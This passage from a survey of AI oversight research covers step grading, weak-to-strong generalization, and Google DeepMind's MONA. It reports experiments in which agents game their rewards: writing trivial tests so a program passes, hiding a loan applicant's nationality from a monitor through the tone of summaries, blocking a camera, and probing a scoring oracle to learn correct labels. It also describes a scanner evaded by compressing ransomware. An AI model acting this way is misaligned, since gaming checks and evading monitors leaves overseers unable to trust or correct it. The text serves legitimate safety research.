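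There is at least a reason to expect a fixed grader to become less useful as the solver improves. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of later work on reasoning models, an accurate reward model is not always effective for training. It must also give clearly different scores to the solver's different attempts, and a reward model that does this for one solver may not do it for another. For example, if a grader rates a beginner's attempts anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, training can favor the better ones. If the same grader rates every attempt by a strong solver at about 0.95, the solver can learn little from the scores, even if they are all correct.

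### Scoring steps by a weaker model's success

Researchers kept developing step grading after R1, partly for subjects where nobody can check the result quickly. *BioPRM* (2026), for example, grades each step of a laboratory protocol in biology. Tayal and colleagues note that step labels are still expensive, and hard to define where people disagree about what makes an intermediate step correct.

One way around the problem of definition is to ask whether a step helps, without asking whether it is correct. Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer:

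$$\text{progress} = P(\text{success after the step}) - P(\text{success before the step}).$$

They measure this chance with a separate model called the prover. Suppose the prover solves a problem 10% of the time from the beginning, and 40% of the time once the solver has set up the right equation. Setting up the equation then earns a reward of 0.30, the difference between the two rates. A step that only restates the question earns about zero, even if it is correct, and a step that makes the prover less likely to succeed earns a negative reward.

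The prover can be weaker than the solver. A very strong solver may reach the answer whether or not a particular step was good, so its success rate is little evidence of the step's quality. A weaker model is more likely to succeed with the right equation and fail without it, but one that is too weak will fail either way and be no help in judging the step. Setlur and colleagues found in theory and in experiments that weak provers could substantially improve a stronger solver. When graders trained on this measure guided a search for solutions, accuracy was more than 8% higher than with outcome-trained graders, and the search used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently.

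This is one of the more hopeful results for supervising a model that surpasses its supervisor. But the weak model only attempts the rest of the problem rather than judging the strong model's reasoning, and measuring its success rate requires an answer key. The method may also undervalue a brilliant step that the weak model doesn't know how to use.

### Learning to find errors from right and wrong verdicts

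Fan and colleagues revisited the finding that a grader trained on outcomes can learn to check steps. In their method, TIPS, a model reads a solution, writes out its own reasoning about it, labels every step, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. The model receives a reward of 1 if this prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, with no feedback on its step labels. Careful checking should lead to better predictions, so training should favor it.

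The researchers also worked out when this should succeed. Let $Z$ be the grader's written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true verdict on the solution, and $R$ whatever the grader can tell before it starts to reason. They prove that

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the amount of information the reasoning contains about which steps are correct. On the right, the first term is how uncertain the verdict is before the grader reasons. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the grader's error rate, $P_e$, and the third is how uncertain the verdict would remain if all the true step labels were known. If the two possible verdicts are equally likely at first, the first term is 1 bit. With a 10% error rate, the second is about 0.47 bits. If the steps fully determine the verdict, as they nearly do in mathematics, the third is zero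 and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

Training on 3,200 solutions raised a small model's average score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, which was higher than the scores of much larger trained step graders and close to o1-mini's 87.9. The improvement depended on written reasoning, since a similar model's score hardly improved when the researchers made it give its labels without reasoning first.

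The gains were smaller for agents that search for information or use software, where the average score for finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, which leaves no clearly wrong step to find. The third term of the inequality is large in such cases.

Training also went wrong with one weaker model. Its verdicts quickly became more accurate, but its step labels improved only briefly and then got worse, a decline that checking only the verdicts would have missed. Fan and colleagues think the model had learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error.

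Better error detection barely helped with the task OpenAI had studied. The small model chose correctly among eight solutions to each problem 72.8% of the time before this training and 73.3% afterward, while perfect selection would have reached 78.1%. The model could already tell which solutions looked best, and locating the errors in the others more precisely rarely changed its choice.

### The first visible error and the first real one

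Most step labels depend on finding the first mistake, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that graders often look for it in the wrong place. Suppose the first line of a solution assumes without justification that a triangle has a right angle. The next three lines apply Pythagoras's theorem correctly, and the fifth gives a side a negative length. A grader who reads forward may accept the first four lines. The first line then gets a good label although it caused the failure, and a solver trained on these labels learns to repeat the unjustified assumption.

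Wang and colleagues' method checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it can support what comes next. If the two answers disagree, a model examines that part of the solution more closely. It then proposes several possible sources of the error, rewrites each one, and checks whether the inconsistency disappears.

The researchers compared this two-way method with one that only reads forward, using arithmetic problems whose length they could control. The forward method was slightly ahead on the shortest problems, 99.4% to 98.4%, but the two-way method led on the longest, 56.5% to 46.6%. Looking back from the consequences helped more as the reasoning grew longer, though both methods got much worse.

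In medical reasoning, where a wrong early decision can lead to a series of plausible statements, the forward method found the first error in 12–34% of flawed cases, depending on the model. The two-way method found it in 27–42%, but it also more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong.

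## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

In Go and mathematics, the rules of the game or an answer key can correct a learner whose teacher is wrong. Without such a check, a model that knows more than its supervisor has only the supervisor's judgments to learn from, including the mistaken ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. The large model usually outperformed the small one that had labeled its training data, a result they called weak-to-strong generalization.

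### A small model as supervisor

The researchers trained a small model on half of a dataset, using correct labels. This model then labeled the other half, with some mistakes, and they trained a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, called the ceiling, shows how well the student could have done if its supervisor had made no mistakes.

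They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a fraction of 0.75. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the imperfect labels worked as well as correct ones.

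This measure does not account for how well the student performed before training. If the same large model had scored 77% from a simple prompt, training on the weak labels would have lowered its score by two points, and the gap recovered would still be 0.75. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor and still do worse than it did before training.

Burns and colleagues expected that the small model's labels would only have to draw out what the large model already knew about the subject. A model that can write complicated programs, for example, probably also has some grasp of whether a program does what the user wanted.

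### Language questions, chess and preferences

All the models came from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, took about ten million times as much computation for the largest model as for the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss that lets the student disagree |
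| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Supervisors of intermediate size |
| Which of two chatbot replies people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

The poor result on preferences is the most worrying, because developers train chatbots using models that predict human preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work badly for superhuman models.

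Weak labels did the clearest harm in chess. With a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the performance gap than smaller ones. Some students with much weaker supervisors chose the right move less often than the same model with no puzzle training. The models had read many chess games in pretraining, so training on the weak labels replaced better judgment with worse.

In bootstrapping, the smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. In chess, this worked better than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly, but it helped only a little with language questions and not at all with preferences.

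### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Training rewards the student for matching every label, including the wrong ones. Suppose a supervisor answers a share $w$ of yes-or-no questions correctly. The student repeats a share $a$ of the supervisor's right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. Disagreeing with a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, so

$$\text{student's accuracy} = wa + (1-w)(1-b).$$

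If a supervisor's labels are right 70% of the time, a student that repeats 95% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones is right 78.5% of the time. If more training raises those shares to 99% and 90%, the student matches the labels more often, but its accuracy falls to 72.3%, close to the 70% it would get by copying every label.

Burns and colleagues observed this kind of decline when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. When the two were closer in ability, accuracy typically kept rising. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Without correct labels, the researchers could stop when the student best matched the weak labels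 on held-out examples, but this captured only about a third of the benefit.

This goes further than most of the reversals in human learning, because the student lost accuracy it had gained. It more closely resembles the virtual-world agents whose teacher never phased out its guidance, although those agents stopped improving rather than getting worse.

More data can make the problem worse. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), larger language models learned to reproduce a smaller model's predictions, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The students beat their teacher only when data was limited. With enough data, their prediction error rose again until it matched the teacher's. A larger model can represent everything a smaller one does, so with enough examples it learns to copy the smaller one.

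In OpenAI's experiments, larger students also repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues suspect that one model's mistakes are hard for another to learn from limited data. But Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now*, found that a larger model learned artificial mistakes more readily than smaller models did. When they reversed every label in a reading test, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) learned the reversed labels perfectly and then did badly on the real test. The results may differ partly because "give the opposite answer" is a simple rule, while a weaker model's real mistakes follow no simple pattern.

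Mathematical work on the subject largely agrees that the student's advantage depends on not fitting the supervisor's labels too closely. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews results showing that a student can exceed its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes, and that the gain grows with the mismatch between student and supervisor. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training labels, and notes that earlier experiments found it critical.

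The student also needs knowledge that the supervisor lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. It examines the possibility that each has knowledge the other lacks, so that together they can cover more than either does alone.

More weak labels can help or harm the student, depending on the conditions. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes a simplified student with the same capacity as its teacher. In some conditions, the student improves on the teacher only if the number of labels falls between two limits. In others, a student with a large enough network keeps benefiting from more labels.

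### Letting the student disagree

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added what they call a confidence loss. Instead of training the student toward the supervisor's label alone, they trained it toward a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{supervisor's label} + \alpha \times \text{student's own verdict}.$$

The student's own label is its current prediction converted to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and, for the largest students, rises to 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

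Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 80%. Plain training pulls the student down toward 30%. If the student's prediction counts as a yes and its weight $\alpha$ is 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so training barely changes the student's prediction.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and stopping training at the best moment added only about 5 points instead of 15. The method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, whose own answers were less reliable. It is also practical only for questions with a few possible answers, because it relies on knowing roughly how often each answer is right.

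The supervisor's influence fades here, as the teacher's did in the virtual worlds, but the student increasingly learns from its own predictions instead of a task reward. If the student is confident in a wrong answer, training makes it more confident in it. Kim and colleagues object that on tasks beyond human ability, nobody could tell whether the student or the supervisor was right.

A different remedy is to leave out labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, which helped when the labels were very poor but not when they were 70–80% accurate. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a learned estimate of which labels to trust. In tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the trusted labels matched those trained on correct ones and sometimes beat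 them. The researchers suggest several reasons, including that the filter favors easier examples early on and that some of the supposedly correct labels were not the best answers.

*SwS* (2025) applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning in mathematics. A generally weaker model supplied the answers to a stronger model's new practice problems, and the researchers removed problems on which the two consistently disagreed. The stronger model still improved by training on the rest.

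### A nearly closed gap in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic reported recovering much more of the gap on preferences, the task on which OpenAI had its worst results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise a newer one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. After five days and 800 total hours of work, the agents had found a method that recovered 0.97.

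The student never trained on correct labels, but the search for the method depended on them. Agents could submit their student's predictions as often as they liked and receive the share of the gap recovered, calculated from the correct labels. Nobody supervising a superhuman model would have such a score. Agents also misused it by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

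The agents' best method also worked for checking mathematical solutions and computer programs. For these tasks, the researchers allowed only the settings of the agents' methods to be adjusted. Another of the agents' methods worked in mathematics but failed on programs because it relied on the student's untrained judgment, which was much worse on programs.

Wen and colleagues tested a full-sized model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, with a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap between the small models. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences before training, and corrects the labels. It raised Sonnet's score by only half a point, which could have been chance, because Sonnet's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit those preferences properly, since they had only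 asked Sonnet to choose between two replies by giving a single letter. Either way, the result shows how much these methods depend on the student already knowing the answer and being able to express it.

### Grading hard problems after learning on easy ones

People can judge easy problems well even when they cannot judge hard ones, so another approach is to supervise the model only on easy problems and hope that it applies what it learns to the hard ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

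Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether models trained on easy problems could handle harder ones. They used the MATH problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. They trained solvers and process reward models on levels 1–3 and gave them no solutions or answers for levels 4 and 5. Because judging a solution is often easier than finding one, they expected a reward model to handle harder problems than a solver trained on the same material could.

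This worked well for choosing among solutions. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 test problems, a solver with 34 billion parameters answered 52.5% correctly when a grader helped choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem. A majority vote among 256 solutions reached about 46%, whether the solver had trained on problems of every difficulty level or only on easy ones. The grader's advantage over a plain vote was larger on the hard problems.

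Sun and colleagues also used a grader to reward a smaller solver with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the solver's accuracy on the same 500 problems, with one attempt at each.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions at every level | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, then rewards for right answers to easy problems | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
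| The same, with step grades and hard problems added | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The solver in the last row beat one that had imitated solutions at every level, and slightly beat the best earlier result from reinforcement learning, 33.0%. But most of its improvement came on the easy problems. On the hard ones, its accuracy rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more correct answers. A second solver, whose grader had learned from OpenAI's human step labels, improved slightly more, from 12.2% to 14.9%. With another training method, adding the hard problems lowered accuracy on them to 10.7%. The evidence that the grader could choose good solutions was therefore much stronger than the evidence that it could train a solver.

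Burns and colleagues had found a similar limit in chess. Models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved on the test overall, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without that training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Weak supervision of reasoning

The labels in OpenAI's experiments covered only answers. A wrong label could teach the student a wrong answer, but it didn't include the steps behind that answer, where the student might have recognized bad reasoning.

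*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compares training on bare answers with training on written reasoning in mathematics. Students trained on a weaker model's answers alone scored 13.64%, slightly below the weaker model's 14.6%. When the weaker model wrote out its reasoning, it scored 74.8% and its students 75.2%. Both differences are small, so they are weak evidence that written steps let a student overtake its teacher, but the experiment suggests that a student gains little from a supervisor that doesn't explain its answers.

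Other experiments used longer demonstrations. According to *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), training on long chains of thought from much weaker models substantially improved the reasoning of stronger ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained strong agents on weak agents' action sequences, including failed attempts. They arranged these sequences in a tree so that the strong agent could learn where good and bad courses of action diverged. They reported substantial gains.

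These demonstrations are like worked examples, and the weak model does not judge the strong model's own steps. *DC-W2S* (2026) comes closer to process supervision by training a process reward model for biology on unreliable step labels, after selecting the labels most likely to be useful. But the stronger model there uses weak supervision to learn to grade steps, rather than solving problems under a weak grader's supervision.

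Reasoning models trained on unreliable rewards can also learn answers without learning to reason. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with few examples, with incorrect rewards, and with proxy rewards used in place of checking the true answer. Some models quickly reached a high training reward by memorizing answers that their written reasoning did not support. Training them on explicit reasoning first restored their ability to handle new problems. Whether a weak reward was enough therefore depended largely on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning.

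### Small models as stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic, partly because the students' pretraining data probably included many of the tasks. Human-written text contains plenty of simple science questions with correct answers, for example, so a large model may need only a hint to produce them. On seven of the language tasks, the largest models often did about as well with five correct examples in a prompt as after training on correct labels. Kim and colleagues argue that weak supervision works only when the strong model already has a clear grasp of the task. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out, especially if a model acquired it through trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did, rather than from human text.

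An experiment with images partly answers this objection. The student had learned from pictures without any labels, so it could not have seen human answers. AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, then labeled pictures for it. The researchers used these labels to train a simple classifier on top of what the student had already learned. This classifier reached 64.2% accuracy against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering about 0.42 of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling.

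The other main objection is that small models and people make different mistakes. Training on human text makes large language models good at predicting what people will say, but gives them little practice at predicting a particular small model's mistakes. A superhuman model might therefore find human mistakes much easier to copy than a small model's. If graders regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model could learn to give the answer they prefer, even when it could give a better one. Burns and colleagues proposed testing the comparison between small models and people directly, for instance by having third graders supervise the strongest available models.

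## Google DeepMind's MONA: approving each step to prevent reward hacking

The methods in the last section try to let a model get past the limits of a weak supervisor. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes keeping those limits on purpose. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent so that it learns only long-term plans whose steps look good to its supervisor. The agent may miss some excellent plans, but people can roughly foresee what it will do.

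MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes two or more actions that together earn a high reward none of them would earn alone. For example, an agent might weaken a test and then pass it. A careful grader may notice a single-step hack, such as a chatbot flattering a user. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because early actions can undermine the checks on later ones or lead to situations nobody has seen before.

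Grading every step is not enough to prevent reward hacking, because reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the rewards for later steps too. The agent therefore learns to take steps that look good and also set up high rewards later, whether or not it earns those rewards honestly.

### Stopping rewards from flowing backward

At step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action that maximizes

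$$r_i + E\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right].$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for the current step, and the sum adds up the rewards for all later steps. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and $E$ takes the average over the ways the task might continue. MONA drops the sum and favors the action that maximizes

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval, the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training is myopic because it ignores later rewards. The approval is not, because the supervisor thinks ahead, but the supervisor must give it without checking how the plan turns out.

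Suppose an agent first chooses the layout of a warehouse and then fills orders in it. The first step earns only approval, and the second earns a reward for speed, which a sensor measures. The supervisor sees no point in either of two unusual layouts and gives both a low score. For simplicity, $\gamma$ is 1.

| First step | Approval | Reward for second step | Ordinary credit for first step | MONA credit for first step |
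|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard layout | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Layout that hides slow deliveries from the sensor | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Odd layout that really speeds up deliveries | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training favors the layout that fools the sensor, while MONA favors the standard one because the reward of 1.0 counts only toward the second step. The agent may still try the deceptive layout by chance, and may even be able to predict that it would lead to the reward, but training will not make that choice more likely. This works even if the supervisor does not notice the trick.

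For the same reason, an agent trained with MONA does not learn the better layout in the last row. It could learn that layout only if the supervisor came to see its value, for example because the agent explained it, and raised the approval above 0.8.

The idea behind MONA predates the name. Farquhar and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that act on a supervisor's approval. An earlier essay, *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, now carries a note that its subject is also called MONA. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies is similar, since each rating affects only the reply it belongs to.

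### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, both agents received the same rewards for the same steps, so the only difference was whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended mostly on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

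After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked to write a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that did sort the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen.

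The second setting was about hidden reasoning. The agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers did not want it to consider nationality, so a monitor penalized any mention of it in the summary. But they had made up the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's income and expenses pointed to the correct decision only 70% of the time. A decision earned 1 if it was correct and −1 if not, so the best average without using nationality was

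$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The ordinary agent scored close to 1, and the monitor almost never objected. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the agent described her finances favorably. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the agent warned that she had very little money left over. Switching nationalities sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the switch.

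The penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They think the model tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The third setting was a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole, minus a small penalty for every move. The researchers wanted the agent to push in only one box, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The ordinary agent used a box to block the camera's view and then pushed both boxes in, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

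*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from data the team released for a neural-network version of this experiment. The ordinary agent hacked its reward 91.5% of the time and did what the researchers intended 7.7% of the time. For MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

| Setting | Training reward, ordinary | Training reward, MONA | Intended goal, ordinary | Intended goal, MONA |
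|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Higher | Lower | Worse on unseen tests | Better on unseen tests |
| Loans | Close to 1 | About 0.4 | Used nationality | Did not use nationality |
| Grid, before move penalties | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The intended score for the grid adds 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second. In all three settings, the agent with the higher training reward did worse at what the researchers wanted.

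### The price of being understood

In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who only later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because a human supervisor would not have approved of it. The further an agent's abilities exceed its supervisor's judgment, the more moves like this it will fail to learn.

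The expertise reversal effect would predict this capability loss, but MONA's designers accept it in advance. Fading out the supervisor worked in DeepMind's virtual worlds, but it would not help here, because training on later rewards instead would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacking.

A MONA agent can still outperform its supervisor. Suppose the approval for an action is the total reward that an expert could expect after taking over from that point. The agent then picks whichever action leaves the expert best placed, even if the expert would not have thought of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly on this approval does at least as well as the expert, whereas a perfect imitator can only match the expert. If the approval is instead based on the best possible actions from each point onward, MONA finds the best possible plan.

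But the supervisor must know how well the expert would do from positions the expert might never have reached. A fixed expert also allows only one round of improvement. AlphaGo Zero kept improving partly by learning from the results of finished games, which MONA would exclude.

The experiments provide little evidence of how much useful ability an agent would lose under MONA. The researchers designed them around a dishonest strategy that earned high reward, and did not set out to include a brilliant honest strategy that the supervisor would overlook. The experiments do show that poor approval hurts performance. In the grid world, the researchers calculated approval from the ideal solution, then added random errors, and the MONA agent did the task less reliably as the errors grew. Letting rewards flow back over a few steps made up for this, and even with large errors there was a setting that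 gave good performance without hacking. Letting them flow back further made hacking more common.

### How a supervisor can approve more

Farquhar and colleagues argue that the drawback is smaller than it seems, because people can often judge a step they couldn't have come up with. In the safest kind of approval, the supervisor judges whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, which rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. The researchers generally prefer that the supervisor estimate how useful the action would be if the agent continued the task. The agent can then use plans that depend on its superhuman speed, or think of something new and explain it.

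A supervisor can also get help, including from other AI systems. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah suggest that one approval could draw on thousands of hours of research into an action's consequences. The research can take much longer than the action, because the supervisor can approve recorded actions after the agent has taken them.

A predictor that is too powerful can defeat the purpose, though. Suppose the loan agent's supervisor consults a prediction market, where people bet on how much reward each summary will lead to. Traders might notice the hidden signals about nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The supervisor would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. Any help the supervisor gets has to improve their understanding of the plan, which is harder than predicting the reward.

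Finally, they reply that the lost strategies include the dangerous ones. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware, while a scanner checks its outgoing files for malicious code. Ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Even if the supervisor had never thought of this trick, an agent trained with MONA would have no reason to learn it unless compression looked useful to the supervisor.

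Whether this is a good trade depends on the task. In Go, where only winning matters, MONA would hold the player back. But when the reward is a rough measure of what people want, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the measure, and the supervisor often can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but they wanted researchers to study the trade before much more capable agents made it necessary.

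### Gaming the approval

Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to make its current step look as good as possible. In the programming setting, some agents wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. This takes only one step, so MONA did not prevent it, although the penalty for long programs discouraged it. MONA also would not prevent an agent from giving a persuasive but false explanation. Such explanations presumably get harder to see through as the gap between agent and supervisor grows.

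The researchers answer that a single step offers fewer opportunities for deception than a long plan and usually does less damage. Designers can keep steps small enough to judge. This argument is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it on an agent much more capable than its supervisor. A highly capable agent might need very small steps, and it's not clear how a supervisor would know when they were small enough.

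A reader of the blog post worried that agents would learn to please their judges without doing anything useful. The researchers replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. A supervisor might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but would probably then approve going back and clicking on the booking page, so the agent would waste some time and still get the table. The agent recovers because the supervisor can recognize the mistake at the next step. A supervisor who cannot follow the agent's plan is much less likely to recognize a mistake in it.

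The way designers calculate approval can also bring back the original problem. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was correct. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed copy, so nationality affected the decisions again, even though training was still myopic.

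MONA rules out two practical ways of grading steps in mathematics, Monte Carlo estimation and the weak prover in *Rewarding Progress*. It counts them as outcome supervision because both depend on later results. Approval has to come from somebody's judgment instead, which costs more.

Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee good behavior. An agent might stumble by chance on a plan in which every step looks good but the result is still a hack. It might also have acquired its own goals in earlier training and take an approved step that serves them later.

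### Pressure to put outcome rewards back

Unlike OpenAI's step grading in mathematics, MONA usually lowers performance on any measure that developers also use as a reward. A company that compared the two programming agents by training reward would choose the one that cheated. To see MONA's advantage, the company would need a better test that it had kept out of training, and no one has such a test for many real tasks.

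Developers could also abandon MONA gradually. Farquhar and colleagues describe intermediate versions in which each step is also credited with rewards from a limited number of later steps. In the grid world, increasing that number tended to improve performance but also made hacking more common. A developer under competitive pressure could keep increasing it, since the improvement in performance would be easier to see than the added risk of hacking.

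In the comments below the blog post, one of the researchers said there was not much serious reward hacking yet, so developers probably did not want MONA. That is now out of date. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, reports that modern agents often cheat, either by writing fixed answers to the tests of their work or by exploiting the tests themselves. MONA would address only part of this, since an agent can write a fixed answer in a single step.

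### Small tests and few successors

The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, and the longer tasks were in a tiny grid world. The team also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled into it, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

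A more important limitation is that none of the supervisors was weaker than its agent. The test grader and the loan monitor used the same model as the agents they supervised, and the programming agent also had instructions to perform badly. The grid world's supervisor had access to the ideal solution. The grader and the monitor overlooked some things, such as whether the tests covered the whole problem, so the experiments show that MONA can work with incomplete supervision, but not how it works when an agent has far more knowledge than its supervisor.

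Heath's paper is the main published follow-up, and it covers only the grid world. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple models trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or to a hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked its reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that usually fails has few chances to hack anything. The result therefore reflects the short training more than the safety of learned approval.

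Caleb Biddulph, who worked on MONA, has since studied a different way to keep an agent's strategies understandable. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) left the model's weights unchanged and had a second model repeatedly rewrite its instructions to earn more reward. In one setting, the reward favored agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. The rewritten instructions often described this strategy openly, while models that learned it through reinforcement learning mentioned it less reliably in their reasoning. Deleting the instructions that described the hack reduced the hacking and kept some of the legitimate improvement. Unlike MONA, this method allows the system to find a hack and relies on someone noticing it in the instructions afterward.

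Google DeepMind (2025) presented MONA as part of its work on keeping AI systems' long-term planning understandable to people. But the researchers wrote under their blog post that the core team had moved on to other projects. No developer has publicly reported using MONA to train a released model.

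## Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

In the loan experiment, the agent trained without MONA hid its use of nationality from the monitor, though the penalty for mentioning it was probably not the cause. In other cases, penalizing written reasoning does seem to have made the reasoning less informative, so the supervisor knew less about the steps after giving feedback on them.

### A record that training can change

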